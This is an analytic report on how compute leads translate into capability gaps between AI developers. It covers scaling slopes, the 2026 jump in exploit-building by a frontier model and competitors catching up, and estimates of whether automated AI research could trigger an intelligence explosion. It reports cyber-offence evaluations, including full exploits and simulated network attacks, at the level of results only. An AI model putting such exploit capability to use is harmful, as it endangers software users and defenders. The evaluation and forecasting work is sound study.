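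For longer, more practical tasks, the slope can be estimated from time horizons. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families. It estimated that the 50% time horizon is proportional to training compute raised to the power 0.454 when methods stay the same. Ten times as much compute therefore makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much compute.

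To turn this into a crossing width, we need to know how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, *a* is 0.454 and the crossing width is 78. The flatter curve that Ord later preferred gives a crossing width of about 1,400.

These figures rest on 30 data points, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons from other test scores. The gains also leveled off somewhat among the largest models, so crossing a threshold at the frontier would take more extra compute. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, suggests that later stages of training may lengthen horizons more efficiently than the initial training on text. That would reduce the extra compute needed.

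The slope also gives a rough estimate of how many months of progress a compute margin represents. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites METR's finding that the frontier time horizon has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the longer horizon from a tenfold margin represents 6 to 11 months of progress, close to the average lag of seven months for Chinese models. A twofold margin represents about two or three months, and a 1.2-fold margin two to four weeks.

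### Slopes that include better algorithms

A leader may also use its extra compute to find better methods. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's time horizon and its total research compute grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. If compute alone caused the growth in time horizon, *a* would be about 1 and the crossing width about 7. But OpenAI's algorithms also improved over those years, partly through ideas from elsewhere.

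This steeper slope is relevant to a competition only if the leader keeps its improvements to itself. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate in which raising both research compute and research staff by 1% eventually makes algorithms about 0.95% more efficient, with compute responsible for a third of the effect. If the leader has more compute and proportionally more researchers, and neither side learns from the other, *a* becomes

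0.454 × (1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.89

and the crossing width falls from 78 to about 9. If the two sides have equally many researchers, *a* is about 0.60 and the width is 27. Both results assume that the margin has lasted long enough to have its full effect on algorithms, and that the risk of failure is constant.

| Task | What differs between the models | *a* | Crossing width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | Compute, with one training recipe | 0.37 | 200 |
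| Short programs | Compute, with one training recipe | 0.18 | 80,000 |
| METR's tasks | Compute, within a model family | 0.45 | 78 |
| METR's tasks | Compute and private algorithms, equal staff | 0.60 | 27 |
| METR's tasks | Compute, staff and private algorithms | 0.89 | 9 |
| METR's tasks | OpenAI's compute and algorithms over time | About 1 | 7 |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures the gap between models in odds. On the scale in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a lead of 482 points means sixteen times the odds. With a lead of 200 points, the two models' chances of solving a single task differ by at most 28 percentage points (64% against 36%).

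CAISI's scores compare models from different developers, so they reflect differences in algorithms, data and release dates as well as compute. Anthropic had a far larger compute budget than Z.ai in 2025, and its Mythos Preview model scored 80% on PortBench, which tests whether models can rewrite a program in another programming language. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 42%. If we treat these scores as success rates, Mythos Preview's odds of success were 5.6 times those of GLM-5.2, equivalent to a lead of 300 points. On GPQA Diamond the two models scored 93% and 91%, so their odds differed by a factor of only about 1.2. The gap between the two companies' models therefore depends on the task, and it is below the factor of 16 on both benchmarks.

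### What can make the crossing narrower

If a task depends on a mechanism that a model either has or lacks, its crossing width can be close to 1. Any compute lead is then enough for the leader to do the task when the other side can't, provided the threshold lies between them. Induction heads are one such mechanism, but nobody has shown that a commercially or militarily important ability depends on one that today's leaders have only just reached.

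A strict pass mark can have a similar effect. Suppose passing an exam requires at least 60 correct answers to 100 independent questions. A model that gets each question right 55% of the time passes about 18% of the time, while one that gets each right 64% of the time passes about 83% of the time. Chance matters less over 100 questions than over one, so raising the odds on each question by a factor of only 1.45 turns a likely fail into a likely pass. The increase in compute isn't always small, though. At the rate scores rise with compute on GPQA Diamond, the nine extra points would take 5.6 times as much compute.

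A strict standard can also show a gap that is less visible with partial credit. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 known software flaws. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, earned 32% of the available credit but never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Again, the models came from different developers, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from compute.

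### What can make it wider

Most measured slopes come from success rates averaged over many tasks, and an average rises more slowly with compute than success on a single task does. Suppose the thresholds of a set of tasks are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a thousandfold range of compute. Even if each task goes straight from failure to success at its threshold, raising the average from 20% to 80% takes 63 times as much compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes this effect in its curves by giving each benchmark a slope that reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The crossing widths of 78 and 200 are therefore probably too large for single tasks.

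GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of METR's tasks near its 50% horizon, which allows a very rough estimate for a single software task. If models master these tasks roughly in order of difficulty, a given task will have mixed results while the average success rate on these tasks rises from about one third to two thirds. That rise multiplies the odds of success by four, as does a rise from 50% to 80%, so it should take the same 5.5-fold increase in time horizon.

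By Whitfill and colleagues' slope, this would take about 43 times as much compute. If "mixed" means a success rate between roughly 10% and 90%, going from 20% to 80% would take about ten times as much compute. This estimate combines results from different models and could easily be several times too high or too low, but it suggests that single tasks cross a threshold with much less extra compute than the averages do.

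Luck in training also blurs a threshold, because extra compute then raises the chance of getting an ability only gradually.

The follower can also catch up by making repeated attempts and checking them automatically, but this takes more compute. A follower with a 20% chance per attempt needs eight independent attempts to reach 83%. With a margin of 2 and models that use the same compute per attempt, it can complete only about a sixteenth as many tasks as the leader.

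If both sides make many attempts, however, a smaller improvement is enough to go from usually failing to usually succeeding. With ten independent attempts, a model has a 20% chance of succeeding at least once if its chance per attempt is 2%, and an 80% chance if its chance per attempt is 15%. On a long task, going from 20% to 80% requires reducing the error rate per step by a factor of only 2, compared with 7.2 for a single attempt. With a hundred attempts, the factor is about 1.5.

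Krajewski and colleagues found signs of this effect in programming tests, where success rose more steeply with training compute when models had more attempts. But differences in difficulty between questions limit the effect. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that the chance of failing a single question falls exponentially with more attempts, while the average failure rate over a whole test falls more slowly because a few questions are extremely hard.

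### What margins of 1.2, 2 and 10 can do

Suppose the leader completes a long task 80% of the time, and each side makes one attempt. The follower's success rate is then 0.8^(margin^*a*). This rate must be 20% or less for only the leader to have crossed the threshold.

| Slope | Margin 1.2 | Margin 2 | Margin 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems, same methods (*a* = 0.37) | 79% | 75% | 59% |
| METR's tasks, same methods (*a* = 0.45) | 78% | 74% | 53% |
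| METR's tasks, more staff and private algorithms (*a* = 0.89) | 77% | 66% | 18% |
| Hypothetical steep task (*a* = 3) | 68% | 17% | 0% |

A margin of 1.2 is too small in every row. It would be enough only if *a* were about 11, 24 times the slope for METR's tasks with the same methods. A leader with this margin could still be the only one past a threshold because of a newly learned mechanism, a strict pass mark or luck, but it would have little reason to expect this for any particular ability.

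A margin of 2 requires *a* to be at least 2.9, about six times the same slope. That margin is also too small for a typical software task if the rough estimate of a tenfold crossing width is right. The most likely exceptions are tasks where both sides can make many attempts and check the results automatically. With a hundred independent attempts and the private-algorithm slope, the crossing width would be only about 1.6.

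Even a margin as large as the crossing width produces a large gap only if the threshold lies between the leader's compute and the follower's. Suppose tasks with *a* equal to 3 have thresholds spread evenly over a thousandfold range of compute. At any time, a leader with a margin of 2 would be the only one across the threshold on only about 0.5% of these tasks, because the crossing takes up almost the whole margin. With a margin of 10, it would be the only one across on 24%.

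A tenfold margin requires *a* to be at least 0.86. The slopes measured with the same methods are lower, but they are averages, and individual tasks probably have steeper slopes. A leader with ten times the compute will most likely be the only one past the threshold on some tasks, including a minority of practical software tasks, and just more reliable on the rest.

This judgment is much less certain than the ones about smaller margins. If the slope for METR's tasks is twice as steep as Whitfill and colleagues estimated, the crossing width is 9 instead of 78, and a tenfold margin is enough even on average. Distillation, however, could shrink the leader's effective margin. Epoch AI found that training on a stronger model's outputs reduced the compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA Diamond and by multiple orders of magnitude on a math test. If distillation reduces a tenfold margin to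 the equivalent of a threefold one, *a* must be at least 1.8 for only the leader to have crossed the threshold.

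## What happened with software exploits in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could often write working attacks on widely used software. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, almost always failed at this. This is the clearest recent case of an AI ability appearing suddenly. Chinese developers began to catch up within months, which is some evidence about how much of the gap was due to compute.

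### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, such as a missing check on the size of incoming data. An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. The mildest exploits only crash a program, while the most serious, called full exploits, let an attacker run any code on the target.

An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, while a defender can often fix a flaw without writing an exploit. Exploiting a flaw is also closer to all-or-nothing, because modern software has several layers of protection and an exploit that gets past all but one may achieve very little. As in other tasks with many steps, a small improvement at each step can make a large difference to the result.

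Older tests of AI models mostly required proof that a flaw existed, usually a crash. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that such proof shows only that someone can trigger the flaw, not that they could use it to do harm. Newer tests require a working exploit.

### The jump in building exploits

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compares how often two models could exploit a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, which Mozilla has since fixed, in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. When Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to turn them into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway on another 29.

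If each model had 400 attempts, the success rates would be 0.5% and 45%, and the odds of success would be about 160 times higher for Mythos Preview. Going from 20% to 80% takes only a 16-fold increase in odds. But if many of the attempts involved the same few flaws, learning to exploit those flaws could account for most of the successes.

Three other tests compared the same two models:

- Anthropic ran them on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash they caused on a five-level scale. The top level is complete control of the program.
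- ExploitGym, a benchmark from several universities, gave them two hours to build a full exploit for each of 898 known flaws, with some of the usual protections switched off.
- AISI gave them a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The network results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

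| Test | What it counts | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws | Working exploits | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitGym | Full exploits, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| Open-source projects | Crashes at the two lowest levels | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Open-source projects | Complete control of the program | 0 | 10 |
| AISI network attack | Average steps, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| AISI network attack | Completed attacks, out of 10 | 0 | 3 |

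Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6 and got about 1.4 times as far through the network. It had at least ten times as many complete successes, or had some where Opus 4.6 had none. Strict scoring can produce this pattern when the underlying skill improves more gradually, but complete successes are what matter to an attacker.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, shows where the other models got stuck. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and scores models on 16 abilities on the way to a full exploit. Cheng and colleagues report that all the models could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models got further. Only Mythos Preview could reliably get past V8's main protective barrier, and it built full exploits for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model built any with the same tools,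 although one built two with its own special tools.

Mythos Preview's lead again looks smaller on a benchmark that gives partial credit. When CAISI ran ExploitBench, Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available credit, GPT-5.5 from OpenAI earned 41%, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 38%. Mythos Preview's odds of earning any given piece of credit were only about twice those of GPT-5.5.

AISI's network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Success on it indicates that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has gained access, but these tests don't show how models would do against a well-defended target.

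Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into one index to judge whether the jump was unusual. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Scoring alone can't explain Mythos Preview's lead, because the index compares it with earlier models on the same kinds of tests.

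Some observers had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI explains that they were partly relying on an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. In AISI's tests, the newer version completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version and GPT-5.5 each completed it in 3. Ten attempts are too few to show a reliable difference, but the newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's harder network test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

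Much of the lead over GPT-5.5 therefore appeared between two versions of one model. This suggests the crossing was fairly narrow, but we can't calculate its width without knowing how much extra training the newer version received.

### No clear jump in finding flaws

Companies found many more flaws once they had Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave it to selected companies and software maintainers through its Project Glasswing program. Across 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 2.4 times its 2025 average in April and 3.6 times in May, according to Epoch AI.

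But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free usage, and OpenAI had started a similar program. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent that much on running them. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four more that weren't real. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. One project with unusually clean code is only a rough test, though, and no benchmark for finding flaws was still hard enough to compare the best models.

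Mythos Preview does seem to have made the search more useful. It raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging how serious flaws were, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. Human experts agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed for Carlini and colleagues. When most of the effort goes into checking suspected flaws, fewer false alarms can make a search worthwhile even if the model is no better at spotting flaws.

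### One gap, several measures

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored close to the best American models on popular general benchmarks. UK AISI and CAISI found a much larger gap on their cyber tests, which included ExploitBench and the network attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models scored 76% on ExploitBench.

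| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit on ExploitBench | 32% | 76% | 2.4 |
| Full exploits on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average | None, since Kimi K3 had no successes |
| Average steps in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 | 1.7 |
| Completed network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 | 6 to 7 |

The same gap in capability makes Kimi K3 look a bit more than half as good as the American models if we count only steps, but unable to do the job at all if we count only full exploits.

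On ExploitBench, the American models' odds of earning each piece of credit were about 6.7 times Kimi K3's, equivalent to a lead of about 330 points on CAISI's scale. The difference in full exploits is probably larger. Kimi K3 fully exploited none of the 41 flaws, but its true success rate could be as high as 7%, since a model with that rate would still fail on all 41 about 5% of the time. Even at 7%, the American models' odds of a full exploit would be over 12 times Kimi K3's.

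Kimi K3 completed one network attack, which shows that it could do every step, though not dependably. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each would give a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as one attempt by the best American models. Repeated attempts would help much less with full exploits if Kimi K3 lacks an ability those exploits require.

### The same gap measured in months

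AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, before AISI had tested Kimi K3. On short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the network attack, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

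The lag was only four months, but the ability to write exploits jumped during that time. GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6, which had managed two Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts, while the best American model by then could produce such exploits routinely. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

In October, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimated the lag again using Epoch AI's cyber index. The best open-weight model was now Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a shorter lag in general capability, averaging four months between January and May 2026. These estimates cover different periods, so they are only weak evidence that followers take longer to catch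 up on cyber tasks than on others.

### How the followers caught up

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that, by the company's account, the model beat leading American models on the CyberGym benchmark and found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, but did less well on other security tests. CyberGym requires a model to cause a crash rather than build a full exploit, and Epoch AI already considered it too easy to separate the best models. A high score is therefore weak evidence that GLM-5.3 could build exploits.

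Stronger evidence came in the autumn. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but researchers at Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six recent Firefox releases, using about $1,000 of compute for each. The model started from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, so the result isn't directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 181 successes.

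In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available in 6 to 12 months. By Anthropic's assessment, it took about three. In the meantime, Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, so even a short lead was useful to defenders.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October. The company removed material about cyberattacks from its training to limit misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

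| Model | Score on Moonshot's in-house test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

All these figures come from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. Kimi K3's score is close to its 32% on ExploitBench, but the tests are different, so the 81% doesn't mean that K3.1 Pro has overtaken the American models that scored 76% on ExploitBench. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models. Still, the improvement on this one test in three months was very large. Kimi K3's odds of success were 1 to 2, and those of the unrestricted K3.1 Pro were 9.5 to 1, a 19-fold increase.

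### Whether compute caused the gap

Compute probably contributed to Kimi K3's deficit but is unlikely to explain all of it. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said her company "didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute", according to Fortune (2026). The US has roughly seven to ten times China's total compute, but the compute gap between these particular models is unknown.

We can use the formula for long tasks to estimate roughly whether a tenfold compute margin would be enough to produce these gaps. Suppose the best American models complete the network attack 65% of the time and Kimi K3 does so 10% of the time. A tenfold margin would produce this gap if *a*, which measures how quickly errors fall as compute grows, were about 0.73. For the gap in full exploits, *a* would have to be at least 0.57.

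Both values lie between the slope for METR's software tasks with the same methods (0.45) and the slope when the leader also has more staff and private algorithms (0.89). A twofold margin is a much less likely explanation because it would require *a* to be at least 1.9.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence against an explanation based on compute alone. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text. If *a* were 0.6, going from 33% to 81% on the in-house test would take about 16 times as much compute, and reaching 90.5% about 55 times as much. Moonshot is unlikely to have increased its total training compute that much in three months.

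The new model did use more compute, but the extra compute went to practice on tasks from hundreds of fields. A fairly small amount of compute may improve a model a lot when a developer uses it for the right kind of training. If so, part of Kimi K3's deficit in July came from training that Moonshot hadn't yet done and could add without building a larger model.

Training data also matters. The most direct test is to compare the two versions of K3.1 Pro, which differ mainly in whether Moonshot removed the cyber material. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed it from both the training text and the practice tasks but kept general coding skills. Removing the material cut the odds of success by a little more than half, from 9.5 to 4.3. The restricted version still did far better than Kimi K3, so a model can learn a good deal about building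 exploits from general training.

That agrees with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues say the company didn't deliberately train the model to build exploits, and the ability followed from improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

Deliberate removal explains part of K3.1 Pro's remaining deficit, but there is no sign that Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.

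The Decoder suggests distillation as another explanation for Kimi K3's results. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so those outputs would contain a lot of general programming but few exploits. A model trained on them could do well on popular benchmarks and badly on ExploitBench.

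This guess is plausible but has little direct support. The Decoder later reported that Kimi K3 also lagged far behind in math, and Anthropic has no similar reason to block math questions. A lack of compute or of training on difficult problems would more naturally explain both weaknesses.

Limits on tokens affect the size of the gap. AISI stopped each network attack after 100 million tokens, when Mythos Preview was still making progress. According to AISI, recent models gain the most from higher limits, so a higher limit might have widened the gap between the leading models and older ones. A limit in dollars would instead narrow the gap, because a follower with a cheap model could afford many more attempts. At the prices AISI used, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

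Spending on the search for flaws could explain much of the rise in the number found during Project Glasswing, but not the results on ExploitBench, where each model starts with a known flaw and has the same number of turns to exploit it.

Anthropic made the largest jump among the American developers without having the most compute. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute in total but did not make that jump first. Anthropic may have put more of its compute into this one model.

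## Whether automated AI research is a threshold

Unlike a model that builds exploits, a model that does AI research could give its developer better models, which could do better research in turn. Most arguments that a small lead can be decisive depend on this loop, and on each round of improvement making the next one come faster. Analysts have tried to work out from the history of AI whether that would happen.

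### How the loop works

The version that analysts study most closely runs on software alone, with compute held fixed. "Software" here means everything in AI development except the chips, including algorithms, training data and training methods. The loop has four steps:

1. A developer runs copies of its best model as researchers.
2. These AI researchers find better software.
3. Better software lets the same chips run more copies, or faster and more capable ones.
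4. The larger workforce finds the next improvements.

But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates both effects with a made-up example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, who together write two papers a month. Whether the next doubling comes faster than the first depends on how many papers it takes.

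| Papers needed for each doubling | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18, 54 | 2 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 6.8 months | Progress fades |
| 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | Progress stays steady |
| 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 2 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months | 0.8 months | Progress accelerates |

In the last row, the times never add up to more than eight months, however many doublings there are. Real software must have limits, so progress would slow down before the eight months were up.

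The returns to research effort, or *r*, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the three rows of the table, *r* is about 0.63, 1 and 1.7. The time each doubling takes follows from it:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

When *r* is 1, the workforce grows exactly as fast as the work gets harder, and the doubling time stays the same. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When it is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and AI progress keeps accelerating through better software alone, which analysts call a software intelligence explosion.

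### Doing all the research and sustaining the loop

In 1965, I. J. Good argued that a machine that could design better machines would be enough to start an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates two thresholds that Good's argument combines. A developer reaches full automatability when AI can make technical improvements as good as those of human researchers, without their help and at the same cost. It reaches self-sustaining acceleration when AI alone can speed up progress, with no growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs.

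Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration. Suppose AI does all the research, the first doubling of software takes a month, and *r* is 0.7. By Forethought's calculation, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in ten months, and progress would keep slowing after that.

Even so, full automation would probably bring a large one-time increase in the speed of software progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, assumes that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and each thinks 30 times as fast. Research labor then grows 900-fold, but in the simplest version of their model software progress becomes only 15 times as fast, because many of the AI researchers would duplicate each other's work and they would have no more compute for experiments than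 before. Surveys of human researchers pointed to speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden settled on a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easiest improvements.

Acceleration might also begin before full automation. In a model by Tadepalli, people always keep some research tasks, but progress can still accelerate if AI takes over the others quickly enough.

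### Estimates of r

Analysts can estimate *r* by comparing the growth in human researchers' effort with the improvement in software it produced. Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition, where the data are best, is 1.4, with a 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for four related fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

Eth and Davidson raised these figures to between 1 and 4 because the figures cover only efficiency, while research also makes models more capable. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers' compute for experiments grew during the years studied, and it would not grow in a loop with fixed compute.

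Davidson and Houlden made similar adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | Estimate of *r* afterward |
|---|---|
| None (image recognition) | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the initial training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers to design new algorithms for | 1.7 |
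| Easy improvements run out by 2030 | 1.2 |

Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the probability that progress would accelerate at about 60%. Most of the adjustments are judgments. They nearly triple the original figure and then bring it down to slightly below where it started, so a modest change to any of them could move the result across 1.

In their simulations, *r* also falls as software approaches its limits. They find about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into one.

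Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used the number of published papers to measure research effort in three fields of AI, and their central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed it.

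Ho and Whitfill have limited trust in the data. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as a design feature of language models that came from image recognition. Counting staff and compute at AI companies leaves out university research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, because they had only an average for the whole period.

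| Source | What it covers | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, March 2025 | AI software, with compute fixed | None given | 0.5 to 2 |
| Forethought, August 2025 | AI software, with compute fixed | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

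Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and it depends on the paper counts.

### Why one number may not be enough

In models with a single *r*, research is one quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore splits AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

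The tasks depend on one another, though less strictly than in the O-ring model. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster and then waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the developer has to spread the same compute over more and more tasks. Acceleration requires both of these ratios to be above 1:

efficiency returns = *e* / *g*

capability returns = (*k* × *s* × *h*) / ((1 − σ) × *g*)

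| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* | Growth in efficiency | 0.92 | Average of four estimates |
| *g* | Growth in research effort | 0.86 | Staff numbers at leading AI companies |
| *h* | Growth in time horizon | 1.93 | METR's tests since 2023 |
| *s* | Share of *h* that comes from software | 0.46 | Whitfill, Snodin and Becker |
| *k* | How fast longer horizons automate work | 1.31 | Lengths of METR's tasks |
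| σ | How easily one task can replace another | 0.61 | An economic model from Epoch AI |

The growth rates are continuous annual rates, so at 0.92 efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. At this value of *k*, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do.

The efficiency returns are 1.07 and the capability returns are 3.45. When cumulative research effort doubles, AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep up the pace. The capability returns exceed the required level by a much wider margin.

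Tadepalli then drew the six inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 49% depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two, as it was in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fifth with the fastest efficiency growth, and in none of those in the fifth with the slowest.

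Existing estimates of efficiency growth differ more than tenfold. One, based on the falling price of running open-weight models, is 1.17 a year and would make the efficiency returns 1.36. Another, which counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of compute, is 0.09 a year and would make the returns about 0.1. Most of the efficiency gains in the second study came from methods that work better with more compute, so progress could slow a lot if compute stopped growing.

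The capability estimate is also uncertain. Only 15 of the tasks Tadepalli used to estimate *k* took people more than four hours. When he included all tasks longer than an hour, *k* fell from 1.31 to 0.52, which would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4.

Neither ratio includes the developer's stock of compute, so in this model a compute lead affects when the loop accelerates but not whether it does. A developer with more compute can run more AI researchers at each level of software, so it reaches the next level sooner. Forethought assumes that doubling research effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. On that assumption, once AI does most of the research, a developer with half the compute would take roughly 1.5 times as long over each stage, and one with a tenth would take roughly four times as long.

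### When compute limits research

Tadepalli's model includes only the compute used to run AI researchers. They also need compute to test their ideas, and a shortage of compute for these tests could stop the loop.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the answer depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If researchers can make up for fewer experiments by planning them better, an explosion is possible as long as the returns to research are high enough. If every advance needs a certain amount of experimental compute, extra researchers eventually add nothing. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

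In a middle case, more researchers always help but compute remains important. With compute fixed, *r* is multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to people. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two thirds, so even their estimate of 1.89 for language models would fall to about 0.6.

To find out which case is realistic, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond by buying a lot more compute per employee, staff and compute are good substitutes. The standard measure of this is the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for good substitutes and close to 0 for inputs that are useful only in fixed proportions.

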